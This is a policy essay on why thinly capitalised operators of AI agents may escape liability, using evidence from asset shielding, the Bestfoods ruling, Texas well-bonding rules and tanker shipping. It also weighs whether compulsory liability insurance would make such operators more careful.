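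Gilles also finds that people with assets, particularly homeowners, usually carry substantial liability insurance. Those policies almost always exclude intentional harm, and they were written before anyone had an AI agent that could break into a booking system. Most agents that people run at home will never do anything worse than that. But if one did serious damage, the victims could usually recover little money, and no company would have been supervising the agent.

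### Is inability to pay the main problem at the largest developers?

According to Trout, Gabriel Weil's forthcoming paper *Overcoming Judgment-Proofness* treats judgment-proofness as the main distortion in the frontier AI industry. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is the main advocate of this view. He would prefer insurance that starts to pay only after a company has used up its own assets, so that all of those assets remain at risk and moral hazard stays low. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil 2026), an article for a general audience, argues for requiring developers to carry liability insurance because insurers would then have their own capital at stake when they assess the risks.

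Trout used to hold much the same view. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), he wrote of an "extreme judgment-proof problem", because hardly anyone could be held accountable after a catastrophe too large to insure. He says the result of the $20 billion test surprised him, and because of it he now considers two other problems at least as important.

The first is the race for market share. OpenAI spent more than $5 billion on research and development in 2024, roughly 150% of its revenue. Some safety work helps a company compete, because customers want a model that makes fewer things up. Work on preventing rare catastrophes doesn't attract customers, so a company in a hurry is likely to put it off. As evidence, Trout points to news reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release, and to OpenAI's decision to disband the team working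 on how to control future superhuman systems. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

A firm that couldn't pay for a catastrophe would neglect the same work, so this evidence of neglect doesn't establish its cause. Looking at firms that could pay would better separate the two explanations. One news report that Trout cites covers Google and Meta as well as OpenAI. If companies with hundreds of billions of dollars also put products ahead of safety, lack of assets can't be the whole explanation. But this is only one report, and even Google couldn't pay for the harm from a pandemic.

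Trout also ranks underfunded safety research alongside or above judgment-proofness as a problem. A developer that discovers how to make models safer pays the full cost at the start, and its competitors can then copy much of the result. Suppose a technique costs $100 million to develop and would save each of four developers $60 million in expected damages. Together they would save $240 million, but no developer would pay for it alone, even if all four had unlimited money and paid for all the harm they caused.

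Much of the disagreement depends on how large an accident one assumes. For an accident costing tens of billions of dollars, Trout's argument applies to Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and by late 2026 also to Anthropic and probably OpenAI, while Weil's applies to the smaller developers, which such an accident would bankrupt.

No operator could pay for a $16 trillion pandemic, and ordinary insurance would help very little, since $20 billion of coverage is about 0.1% of the loss. For harms of that size, Weil suggests on the website of the Institute for Law & AI that courts award punitive damages after near misses, meaning smaller accidents that come from the same danger but that a company can afford to pay for. He concedes that this would not work for dangers that give no warning.

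Weil and Trout are both writing about frontier developers, but Weil's reasoning applies better than Trout's to small firms that rent a model. The invoicing company may be racing its competitors for customers, but it trains no models and has no basic safety research to underfund. It neglects payment limits and human approvals, which mostly protect strangers whose losses it couldn't cover. The Lawfare essay's view is that judgment-proofness, racing and slow regulation combine to weaken safety. This is perhaps most convincing for mid-sized developers, which are under pressure to keep up with Anthropic and OpenAI but have far less cash.

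### Judgment-proof by design

A firm that could pay for its accidents may put its assets where the people it harms can't collect them. *The Death of Liability* (LoPucki, 1996) argues that businesses and people can lose only the assets they leave exposed to liability, and can earn just as much without exposing any. It describes four ways to protect property: borrow against it, put it in someone else's name, hold it in forms that the law exempts from seizure, or move it abroad.

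Suppose the version of the invoicing company that has $10 million in assets wants to protect them. It registers a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns, and gives it $50,000. The subsidiary opens the account with the model developer, starts the agents and sends the payments, which makes it the operator. The parent still owns the software, the computers and the trade name, and leases them to the subsidiary. When customers pay their subscriptions, the subsidiary passes the money to the parent as rent, licence fees and dividends, so its balance rarely rises above $50,000.

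If a fault in the agents costs strangers $10 million, they can sue the subsidiary and win, but they will collect at most $50,000 unless a court also holds the parent responsible. They can't seize the computers and software, because the subsidiary only leased them. The subsidiary has already paid out last year's profits, and the law makes it hard to recover payments that a company made honestly before it could foresee trouble. If the parent supplied the $50,000 as a secured loan, it may even be repaid before the victims, although courts tend to be suspicious of loans between a company and its owner. The parent can then register another subsidiary and continue the business.

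On the invented figures from Shavell's model, the company would pay $330,259 a year for care and expected damages without the subsidiary. With the subsidiary, it can lose at most $50,000, so it spends nothing on care. The chance of an accident rises from 1% to 10%, and the company expects to pay $5,000 a year in damages. It saves $325,259 a year, less the cost of running the subsidiary. Strangers, who would otherwise be fully compensated, bear an average of $995,000 a year in losses.

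Companies also take each of these steps for innocent reasons. They set up subsidiaries to reduce taxes or enter a new market, and they lease equipment because it is cheaper than buying. If Anthropic harmed people, they could not claim the computers it rents, but nothing suggests that it rents them for that reason. These ordinary reasons make it hard to prove that a company is deliberately shielding its assets, though the motive doesn't change how much victims can collect.

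### Borrowing ahead of the victims

Secured debt gives a lender first claim on particular property if the borrower doesn't pay. A company whose secured debt exceeds what its property would fetch at auction is judgment-proof, because the lender takes all the proceeds. LoPucki explains that victims who understand this often don't force a sale. Lenders will lend more than the auction value because they expect a working business to repay them from its earnings, and they charge higher interest for the extra risk.

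LoPucki reports that unsecured creditors recovered between about 6 and 27 cents on the dollar in 1926 and 1927, depending on the type of liquidation. By 1976 the average in bankruptcy was less than one cent. Not all of that fall was due to attempts to avoid liability, since new laws in the 1960s made it much easier to borrow against business property.

*Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) analyses the incentives with an example based on New York taxis. An entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a medallion, a resalable licence to run a cab, which keeps its value. The business will earn $200, and there is a 10% chance of an accident that does $1,000 of harm. If the loan is secured, the lender takes the medallion after an accident and the victims get the $200. If the victims are paid before the lender, they get the full $500. The lender then charges about 11% interest instead of nothing,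 because an accident would wipe out the whole loan. Securing the loan makes the entrepreneur $30 better off on average, and the victims $30 worse off.

The secured loan can also make the entrepreneur more careful. Suppose the chance of an accident is 20%, and the entrepreneur can cut it to 10% through effort that costs the equivalent of $18. With the secured loan, the entrepreneur keeps $200 if nothing goes wrong, so the lower risk is worth $20 to them and justifies the effort. With the riskier loan, the entrepreneur pays $33 of that in interest and keeps only $167. The lower risk is then worth $16.70, so the entrepreneur doesn't make the effort and the cab is less safe.

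That result holds only if the amount of borrowing is fixed. An entrepreneur who can choose how much to borrow will borrow another $200 against the earnings and spend or hide the money. The lender still charges no interest, because the medallion and the earnings cover the whole loan. The victims get nothing after an accident, and the entrepreneur no longer has any reason to make the effort. Che and Spier conclude that the danger comes more from how much a firm can borrow with priority over its victims' claims than from secured lending itself.

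An operator of AI agents could do the same with its computers and subscription income. A company that had signed up customers for three years could borrow against their payments, hand the cash to its owners, and run its agents with almost nothing at stake. A bank would probably ask the founders of a small company to guarantee such a loan personally. LoPucki points out that the owners of small companies therefore have unlimited liability to their banks but limited liability to the people they injure.

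### What holds firms back

Many firms still have assets that victims can reach, which is puzzling if shielding is so profitable. *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing*, by Schwarcz, argues that shielding usually doesn't make sense for a business. White's *Corporate judgment proofing* also disputes LoPucki's thesis and, according to Schwarcz, found no evidence in company data that shielding was spreading. LoPucki accepts that legal costs, public relations and social norms had kept the largest businesses from shielding their assets. He expected computers to weaken those restraints by making it cheap to keep separate records for many companies.

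Lenders and customers are often wary of a subsidiary with only $50,000. A bank can refuse to lend to it without a guarantee from the parent company, and a large customer can require one before giving the subsidiary's agents access to its accounts. These demands make it more expensive for the parent to shield its assets, and some parents will decide not to bother. But a guarantee covers only the party that asked for it, and strangers whom the agents might harm have no opportunity to ask for one.

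Reputation protects strangers more, because the parent can lose future business after an accident even if the victims can't sue it. That gives the parent a reason to take care, though it doesn't increase the $50,000 that victims can collect. A company as well known as Alphabet would have a lot to lose, while a parent that sells under a different name for each subsidiary might lose very little.

Cheap liability insurance has also discouraged businesses from making themselves judgment-proof, according to LoPucki. A business that can insure itself at modest cost has little reason to pay lawyers to hide its assets. Operators of AI agents may not be able to get such insurance, and any who find cover expensive or full of exclusions will have more reason to consider running their agents through a subsidiary.

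Much of the evidence on how owners shield assets from legal claims comes from older industries. Che and Spier report that owners of large taxi fleets in New York split them into companies with two or three medallions each and borrowed heavily against the medallions, which were worth about $275,000 apiece. Some borrowed more after they had lost in court, which was illegal. Che and Spier also cite a 2003 survey in which 35% of people with more than $1 million had a plan to protect their assets, up from 17% three years earlier. These figures don't show how many operators of AI agents shield their assets, and the share may differ a good deal between well-known software companies and start-ups with one product.

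Taxi owners can limit their losses by splitting a fleet among small companies because cabs usually crash one at a time, so each accident puts only one company's assets at risk. AI agents that share a fault can all fail together, and a hundred subsidiaries with $50,000 each would then lose $5 million in total. An operator would lose less if it put all its agents in one subsidiary with $50,000.

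## What have other hazardous industries shown?

Economists have looked for judgment-proof behaviour mostly among firms that handle chemicals, oil or gas, where regulators have long kept records of spills and abandoned sites. Their findings apply to operators of AI agents only by analogy.

### Does risky work move to firms that can't pay?

In 1973 the manufacturer Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Allied sold Life Sciences the raw materials and bought the finished pesticide. Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant, and both companies illegally discharged the chemical into the James River. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined Life Sciences $3.8 million. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) reports that the company was worth $32 by then and never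 paid the fine.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, examined the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980 to see whether such arrangements were common. They focused on hazards such as workplace carcinogens, which make people ill long after exposure. A large firm that foresees such claims has years to avoid them, for example by closing its hazardous processes and buying from small companies instead. Liability for these illnesses grew in the early 1970s, and Ringleb and Wiggins concluded that the wish to escape it had increased the number of small corporations by roughly 20%. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, likewise found that small firms produced more in industries where workers' exposure to hazardous materials created legal risk.

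The number of small firms in an industry can't show why large firms contracted work out, because firms also do this to save on wages or to use specialists. A 20% increase in all small corporations also seems very large for a change in liability that mattered mainly to hazardous industries.

Alberini and Austin tested the same idea by comparing injuries from chemical spills across US states from 1987 to 1995. In states with a negligence rule for polluters, having 1% more large manufacturing plants was associated with 1.73% more injuries, and the number of small plants made no clear difference. In states with strict liability, having 1% more plants with fewer than 20 workers was associated with 1.24% more injuries, and the number of large plants made no clear difference. One would expect this pattern if strict liability led large firms to pass dangerous work to small ones.

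This support is weak, though. Alberini and Austin had no data on assets and used the number of workers instead, but a plant with ten workers may belong to a rich company. Their estimates of strict liability's effect on injuries also change sign depending on the method. In a simple comparison, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as similar states without it. Allowing for permanent differences between states reduced the gap to about 40%. Once they allowed for states with bad spill records being more likely to adopt strict liability, they estimated that states with strict liability had about half as many injuries as states without it.

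Oil shipping showed the opposite result. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress raised the federal limits on liability for spills and allowed states to set their own rules. Twenty states set no limit on liability. Industry groups warned that the major oil companies would stop running tankers in US waters and leave the trade to small carriers with few assets. Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, found that the major companies instead increased their share of the trade. Roughly the 20 largest oil companies carried 28.8% of the crude oil shipped by water within the United States in 1989 and 62.2% in 1990. Their share stayed at about two thirds until the data end in 1996.

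Brooks explains this with an example in which an oil company can ship its own oil or hire a carrier that could pay only half the damages from an accident. If victims can't sue the oil company for the rest, hiring the carrier raises the two firms' joint profit from 79 to 86. But the carrier takes less care, so accidents are more likely. If the oil company always had to pay what the carrier couldn't, the joint profit would be 76, and the oil company would do better to ship the oil itself. Hiring the carrier is more profitable only if the chance that the oil company has to cover the shortfall is below 70%. When the damage from an accident doubles, that threshold falls to about 57%. Greater liability can therefore discourage a firm from using judgment-proof contractors, provided victims have a reasonable chance of collecting from the firm that hired them.

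The oil companies did take other steps to protect themselves. Many moved their US shipping into separate subsidiaries, often with names unrelated to the parent's, and Texaco took its name off a fleet of 31 tankers. Exxon also renamed its shipping business, citing the new law as one reason, but denied trying to avoid liability. Brooks counts a subsidiary's shipments as the parent's, so his figures show that the oil companies took over more of the shipping, but not that they put more assets at risk. The companies' share more than doubled over 1990 as a whole, but Congress didn't pass the law until August, so they may have been responding to the spill itself or to the prospect of the law.

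Shipowners also found a way to delay the law's requirement that they prove they could pay for a spill. Certificates issued under the old rules remained valid for up to three years, and an owner who changed a ship's operator could apply under the old rules again and gain another three years. The Coast Guard received 615 applications in December 1994, compared with about 124 in a normal month.

### What owners do when the law protects them better

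In 1998 the US Supreme Court's ruling in *United States v. Bestfoods* made it harder to hold parent companies responsible for pollution by their subsidiaries, which created something close to an experiment. Under the federal Superfund law, polluters must pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million for sites on the national priority list. When a subsidiary couldn't pay, some federal appeals courts had made its parent pay if the parent controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to. Other courts had made the parent pay only if it had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. A parent would still be liable if it ran the polluting plant itself, but no longer for ordinary oversight of a subsidiary.

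The ruling gave parents more protection in the regions that had used the broad tests and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two sets of regions from 1994 to 2003. Their data cover 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They made comparisons among plants with the same parent and among plants that used the same chemicals, so a change in one company's fortunes or in the use of one chemical shouldn't distort the result.

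In the five years after the ruling, toxic releases into the ground rose by 5% to 9% at plants whose parents had gained protection, compared with the others. For plants with publicly traded parents, the increase was about 17%. Releases didn't rise at plants that had no parent company and so had nothing to gain from the ruling. That makes it less likely that a local boom or change in public attitudes caused the increase.

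Akey and Appel also examined why the plants polluted more. Changes to equipment and production processes that reduce pollution became 15% to 17% less common, while output and employment hardly changed. In terms of the theory, the plants took less care but kept their activity level about the same. The increase in pollution was concentrated among less solvent subsidiaries, and among parents that were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. The share of subsidiaries with a high-risk credit score also rose by about 23%.

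The estimate has some weaknesses. Plants report their own emissions, although the EPA can penalise them for false reports. Nearly 85% of the records, each covering one chemical at one plant in one year, show no release into the ground, so the percentage could depend on the statistical treatment of zeros. Akey and Appel say that another treatment made no material difference. The ruling divided the country along the boundaries of only eleven court circuits, so a change in one large region might have produced the result, but the result held when they left out each circuit in turn.

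An increase of 5% to 9% is much smaller than the basic theory predicts for a company that suddenly has almost nothing to lose. But many of the subsidiaries could pay for their own clean-ups, so protecting their parents from liability made little difference. Separate federal rules on storing and disposing of hazardous waste also stayed in force.

### Texas makes oil producers show they can pay

The fullest evidence comes from Texas, which tried a remedy. An oil or gas well that has stopped producing needs to be plugged, or sealed, to prevent methane leaks and contaminated groundwater. If the producer goes out of business before doing this, the well becomes an orphan well. In the online appendix to a study of the Texas industry, Boomhower estimates that an orphan well causes about $119,900 in damage on average, nearly all of it from the risk to groundwater, but cautions that the figure depends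 on strong assumptions. Two fifths of the state's producers earned less than $119,900 in a year, and only one in five had annual revenue above about $1 million.

In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer to back its obligations with a financial guarantee, or bond. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) explains that insurers charged according to a producer's finances and safety record, so firms that had been relying on bankruptcy had the most to change. The requirement took effect when a producer renewed its annual licence, starting in March 2002. The state chose each producer's renewal month, so Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could compare producers that already had to have a bond with similar ones that didn't yet need one.

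Many small producers left the industry. The table divides producers into five groups by size and shows the percentage that left each year. Years run from March to February.

| Size of producer | 2001 | 2002 (rule takes effect) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Third fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
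| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Across all sizes, the rule raised the exit rate by roughly 5 to 7 percentage points, from a base of about 10%. A fall in oil prices or a national recession could also have raised it, so Boomhower compared Texas with neighbouring Louisiana, which had no such rule, and estimated an effect of 7.5 points.

Most of the wells kept producing under new operators. Among the smallest 60% of producers, 15.6% of leases (sites they had the right to produce from) passed to an unrelated operator in the year the rule took effect, compared with 9% in the years around it. For their most productive leases, the share rose from 3.9% to 12.8%. The smallest 80% of firms produced about 5% less as they came under the rule. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, and the rest came from costly wells that may have done more harm than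 good.

The environmental effects are larger than those in the *Bestfoods* study. Firms that left the industry abandoned about 0.08 wells per lease they operated before the rule and about 0.025 afterwards. The number of new orphan wells fell from around 16 a month to 3. At $119,900 of damage per well, 13 fewer a month would prevent about $19 million of damage a year. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter overall and by a third among the smallest 80% of firms, with no meaningful change among large producers. Blowouts (sudden, uncontrolled releases from a well) fell by 69% per active drilling rig.

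Some of this improvement came from firms taking more care and some from careless firms leaving. The American Economic Association reports that the small drillers with the worst environmental records left the market. People who live near the wells benefit either way, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to copy the rule, because a rule that works mainly by removing firms will also remove some that would never have hurt anyone.

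The evidence on blowouts is the weakest. The records often don't identify the operator, so Boomhower could use only statewide totals and couldn't check whether the decline came from small firms. Comparing Texas with Louisiana reduces the estimated decline from 66% to 51%, with a margin of error from about 5% to 97%. Boomhower also measures the declines in blowouts and violations from June 2001, when the law passed, nine months before any producer needed a bond under it. Small firms may have improved early to get better terms from insurers, but something else could have changed that summer. Boomhower lists eight other rules that the Texas regulator adopted in 2001 and 2002, most of them procedural, and thinks they are unlikely to explain the results.

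The result for orphan wells is firmer, although the rule may have increased the number of abandoned wells at first. Small firms that left in the year the rule took effect seem to have abandoned wells at about the same rate as those that left earlier, but many more firms left that year.

### Old wells pass to small firms

The Texas rule moved wells from small firms to large ones, but aging wells usually pass from larger firms to smaller ones. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) tracks hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas between 1992 and 2023. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), about 8% of wells change operators in a typical year. Wells that earn little are the most likely to be sold, and the buyer is usually smaller than the seller.

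These sales can be innocent, because a small firm with low running costs may be able to keep a nearly exhausted well profitable for years after a large firm would have closed it. But a large firm may also sell a well to avoid the plugging bill, typically $20,000 to $180,000, by passing it to a buyer that can go bankrupt instead of paying.

Both explanations predict that old wells will pass to small firms, so the sales alone can't distinguish them, and what happens to the wells afterwards is more informative. Transferred wells produce about as much as other wells, but once they stop producing, they are 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years after the sale. If the buyer's lower costs were the only reason for a sale, the well should produce more or for longer, and the buyer should plug it as reliably as the seller would have.

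The size of the buyer makes a considerable difference. Compared with wells that a large firm kept, wells that went from a large firm to a small one were about 9 percentage points less likely to have been plugged. The gap was about 13 points for wells sold by one small firm to another and about 4 points for wells that a small firm kept.

This fits the view that some sellers are avoiding liability, but it doesn't rule out efficient sales. Wells sold to small firms are more likely to remain in production, as one would expect if the buyers had lower costs. Sellers also choose which wells to sell. If they tend to sell the ones that are hardest to plug, those wells might have stayed unplugged under any owner. The 13-point gap between small firms is weak evidence of this, because a small seller has less reason than a large one to look for a buyer that can't pay. Some of the buyers may have been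 even poorer than the sellers, though. A well that is still unplugged after five years also isn't necessarily abandoned.

The four states already require some form of financial guarantee for plugging. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026) reports that state requirements are often too low to make companies plug their wells. The averages combine data from four states over three decades, so they don't show whether the Texas rule slowed these sales.

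### What carries over to AI agents

The firms that responded most to a change in liability were usually the ones least able to pay. In the *Bestfoods* study they were the less solvent subsidiaries, and in Texas they were the small producers. Consistent with this, Ohlrogge found that water pollution rose as firms approached bankruptcy. The pattern held across firms with different products, regulators and kinds of accident, which makes it more likely that a thinly capitalised operator of AI agents would behave similarly.

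The size of the effect is much harder to apply to AI agents. Pollution rose 5% to 9% at plants that still had to follow detailed rules on hazardous waste. Operators of AI agents face few comparable rules on testing or permissions, so safety depends more on liability, and a gap in liability could have a larger effect. But software customers notice many faults that a factory's customers would never see, which gives operators a reason to be careful that a polluting plant lacks.

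The 65% to 76% fall in orphan wells in Texas is probably a poor guide to what the same rule would do for AI. A well stays in one place, and the state knows who operates it and roughly what it will cost to plug. The state also inspects the well and can refuse to renew the operator's licence. An insurer can look up how many wells a firm has abandoned and how often it has broken the rules. The invoicing company from the earlier examples needs no licence to run its agents. It could change the model they run on in an afternoon, move them to a server abroad or restart them under another company's name. Shipowners changed operators on paper to gain three years under weaker rules, even though the Coast Guard could see their ships. Even if the invoicing company kept its agents in place and under its own name, an insurer would have little loss history to go on, and last year's record might describe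 a different model with different permissions.

Plugging is also an easier problem than preventing accidents. Every well eventually needs to be plugged, so the bond covers an expense that is sure to occur. Harm from an AI agent may never happen, and nobody can know its size in advance. Blowouts are a closer comparison, but the evidence on them is less precise.

Moving the work to larger firms might also bring less benefit. Boomhower's model assumes that accidents at different wells are independent, so a firm with many wells can pay for an accident at one out of the earnings of the others. A large operator whose agents all run on one model doesn't have that protection, because a single fault can affect all the agents at once. It would still have more assets than a small operator, and perhaps a safety team.

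Texas producers also couldn't protect their assets by borrowing against them, because under state law an insolvent producer's cleanup costs are paid before its secured lenders. Operators of AI agents generally can use this strategy, which Che and Spier describe. A rule that relied on an operator's own assets would therefore work less well for AI than the Texas experience suggests, unless it also required victims to be paid before lenders.

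AI agents may be easier to deal with in one respect, because most of the harm they cause should come to light sooner than the illnesses that Ringleb and Wiggins studied. Those illnesses appeared long after exposure, which gave owners years to move their assets or close the company. The victim of the Medicare portal breach learned of it after 84 days, which is slow for a computer intrusion but very fast compared with an occupational cancer. With so much less time to act after the harm, an owner who wanted to escape liability would have to keep the company short of assets from the start.

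Brooks's evidence on tankers is most relevant to large companies that could hire a small operator instead of running AI agents themselves. If a bank knew it would have to pay any damages the invoicing company couldn't, it would have reason to inspect that company's agents or keep the work in-house. If victims had no claim against the bank, it could choose an operator on price alone.

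## Would compulsory liability insurance make operators more careful?

Under the Texas bonding rule, insurers scrutinized oil producers and charged careless firms more. A legislature could similarly require the two-founder invoicing company to carry $10 million of liability insurance before it runs any agents. The company wouldn't buy this cover voluntarily, but a mandate would make it pay the premium every year, whether or not an accident happens. It would then be paying in advance for a loss that it would otherwise never have paid in full.

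A Pigouvian tax is a charge equal to the harm one does to others. In *Outsourcing regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue that insurance premiums can serve the same purpose. In a condensed version for the Cato Institute, they add that an insurer has a better reason than a government agency to set the charge correctly, because it loses money if it charges too little.

### How the premium affects care

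Whether the premium makes an operator more careful depends on what the insurer knows about the operator's precautions. According to Proposition 3 in Shavell's paper, operators who must insure in full take efficient care if insurers can observe their care, and no care at all if insurers can't.

If the insurer can observe the company's care and base the premium on it, each dollar spent on care lowers the premium by as much as it lowers the average harm. Under strict liability, the company then spends the efficient amount on care, $230,259. At that level, the chance of an accident is 1% and a fair premium is $100,000.

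If the insurer can't observe how careful the company is, the company pays the same premium either way and an accident costs it nothing more, so it spends nothing on care. The insurer expects this and charges $1 million, the average harm when the chance of an accident is 10%. That is double the average harm without insurance, when the company took some care because it had its own $2 million to lose.

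The table compares these results for the company with $2 million. The last row describes a policy that pays only for losses above $2 million, the type Weil prefers.

| Insurance | Care | Chance of accident | Average harm | Premium | Deploys for a benefit above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $69,315 | 5% | $500,000 | none | $169,315 |
| Full, insurer sees care | $230,259 | 1% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $330,259 |
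| Full, insurer can't see care | $0 | 10% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Above $2m only, insurer can't see care | $69,315 | 5% | $500,000 | $400,000 | $569,315 |

Compulsory insurance makes the company more selective about what it deploys, even if the insurer can't observe how careful the company is. With full cover, the company offers its service only if the benefit exceeds $1 million. Society gains if the service is worth less than $569,315 a year, which is what it cost before insurance, including care and average harm. If the service is worth between $569,315 and $1 million, society loses because the company withdraws something useful. Above $1 million, society loses because the company keeps offering the service but takes no care.

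A policy that leaves the first $2 million of any loss with the company avoids the worst of this. The company is as careful as it was without insurance, and it bears the full cost of its service, so it deploys only when the benefit justifies that cost. Victims recover everything if the company still has its $2 million when the accident happens. If the founders have paid that money to themselves as dividends, the victims will be short by that amount.

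Insurance with premiums that don't depend on care does the most damage among operators that could pay for their own accidents. The company would cut its spending on care from $230,259 to zero if it had $10 million. If it had $1 million or less, it would spend nothing on care even without insurance, so the mandate can't make it less careful and may stop it from offering a harmful service. This is a reason to exempt firms that can show they have enough money to cover the accidents they might cause.

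Shavell assumes that operators can afford the premium. A company with $500,000 couldn't pay a $1 million premium in advance, even for a service that would earn the money back within the year. The mandate would keep such a company out of the market unless an insurer agreed to instalments or found a way to observe how careful it was.

The legal rule also matters because liability insurance covers only what the law makes an operator pay. Under negligence, a company that takes due care owes nothing, so in Shavell's model its premium falls to zero and it has no reason to limit the harm that due care doesn't prevent. If victims can rarely prove carelessness, premiums will be low for careless operators as well. In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI also criticized the draft for wrongly suggesting that insurance could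 make AI companies bear their costs without liability.

### What an insurer could check

Shavell expects insurers to be better at checking whether a firm has installed equipment than at checking how its staff behave. Operators of AI agents take both kinds of precaution.

An insurer could read an agent's permissions from its settings, and a bank could confirm any limit on daily payments. The insurer could also name the model version in the policy and require notice before the operator changed it. Agents can log each action, which would give insurers far more information than most have about a warehouse or a driver. Nor would the insurer need to rely on the operator's own test results. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that insurers can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails, which was never possible with a nuclear plant.

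Human approval is harder to check. A log may show that an employee approved 400 payments in an afternoon, but not whether they read any of them. The insurer also can't easily tell whether the operator runs undeclared agents or has rewritten an agent's instructions since the last inspection. Both the insurer and the operator may be unaware of a fault in the model itself.

In practice, insurers have collected much less data on their customers' use of AI than they could. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market, surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, the survey found that insurers were "remote to insureds' use of AI" and gathered little data on it when they wrote policies.

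Measures that limit the damage from an accident, such as permissions, payment limits and backups, are among the easiest things to check. They are also the measures a thinly capitalised operator is most likely to neglect. For example, the company with $2 million left out the $40,000 system for reversing mistaken payments.

Insurance can make the company much safer for strangers even if the insurer can verify only that system. The company installs it because doing so cuts its premium from $1 million to $150,000. It spends nothing on preventing accidents, so their chance rises from 5% to 10%. But each accident does so much less damage that the average harm falls from $500,000 to $150,000, and the total cost to society falls from $569,315 to $190,000.

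Insurance would also help if the insurer could measure prevention only roughly. If the premium fell by 20 cents for every dollar by which prevention reduced the average harm, the company would spend $69,315 on prevention, the same as without insurance. If it fell by 50 cents, the company would spend $160,944 and the chance of an accident would be 2%. For a company with $10 million in assets, the premium would have to fall by the full dollar just to keep prevention spending at its uninsured level. So the fewer assets an operator has, the less of the reduction in harm its insurer must pass on to keep it as careful as it would be uninsured.

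### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Ben-Shahar and Logue think insurers often regulate better than governments do. Insurers offer discounts for precautions, inspect premises, teach customers how to avoid accidents and refuse to cover the worst risks. Some also pay for safety research, as US car insurers do by funding an institute that crash-tests new cars. US car insurers also offer discounts of up to about 20% to owners who install a device for tracing stolen vehicles. A government usually orders everyone to take the same precaution, whereas an insurer can put a price on it and let each customer decide whether it's worth the money.

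Fuel storage tanks are one of Ben-Shahar and Logue's best examples. When a change in the law made tank owners switch from a government clean-up fund to private insurance, accidents fell by more than 20%. They cite an estimate that this prevented 3,000 leaks in Michigan over eight years and saved $400 million in clean-up costs. However, the study compared private insurance with a public fund, which gives owners very little reason to be careful, so it doesn't show that insured owners are more careful than owners with their own money at stake. A tank is also the kind of equipment an insurer can inspect.

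Workers' compensation is a closer parallel to a mandate, because US states make employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault and require them to insure. Trout reports that injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945 as insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Factory machinery also improved over those years, so insurers were not responsible for the whole decline. The Cato Institute article says there is direct evidence that basing premiums on a firm's claims improved safety, especially among larger firms. This is less encouraging for small operators of AI agents, because if a firm has a serious accident only once in 20 years, an insurer can learn very little from its claims record about whether it is careful or lucky.

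Monitoring may work better than claims records for such firms. Trout's longer paper cites a study of American drivers who let their insurer track their driving in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer still. The study gives little evidence of how drivers who refused would have behaved if tracking had been compulsory, and a mandate for AI operators would have to cover the reluctant ones.

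Sceptics doubt that these examples are typical. Trout credits the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz (not the Schwarcz who wrote about judgment proofing) with the point that competition can discourage insurers from investing in safety. If one insurer pays engineers to make the invoicing company safer, a rival that didn't pay for the engineers can offer the company a lower premium the next year. Sceptics also object that insurers' safety work often only offsets the moral hazard that insurance created.

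The sceptics' objection is weaker for judgment-proof operators than for industry in general. When insurance makes a well-capitalised company less careful, the insurer's inspections may only restore the care the company would have taken uninsured. But a company with almost nothing to lose would take little care without insurance, so even mediocre inspections could leave strangers better off.

The evidence from pollution insurance is mixed. Trout finds that insurance against frequent, minor pollution has sometimes made firms pollute more, and has at best reduced pollution slightly. Insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from waste tanks, appears to have made it less likely, because insurers put more effort into customers that could cost them a great deal at once.

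### The lesson of cyber insurance

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) is the most direct challenge to insuring AI. It examines cyber insurance, which companies buy against hacking and data breaches. Cyber insurance resembles AI insurance because the technology changes quickly and intelligent attackers adapt to defences. According to Trout, who responds to their argument at length, Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to struggle to price the risk of any particular AI company. Cyber insurers have relied largely on crude measures, such as a customer's size and industry.

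Cyber insurers have also sometimes found it cheaper to reduce liability than to reduce harm. After a breach, some provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, because the findings might have helped victims prove negligence. The policyholder was then less likely to lose in court but more likely to suffer the same breach again. If an insurer treated the invoicing company's agent logs the same way, the mandate could make the agents more dangerous.

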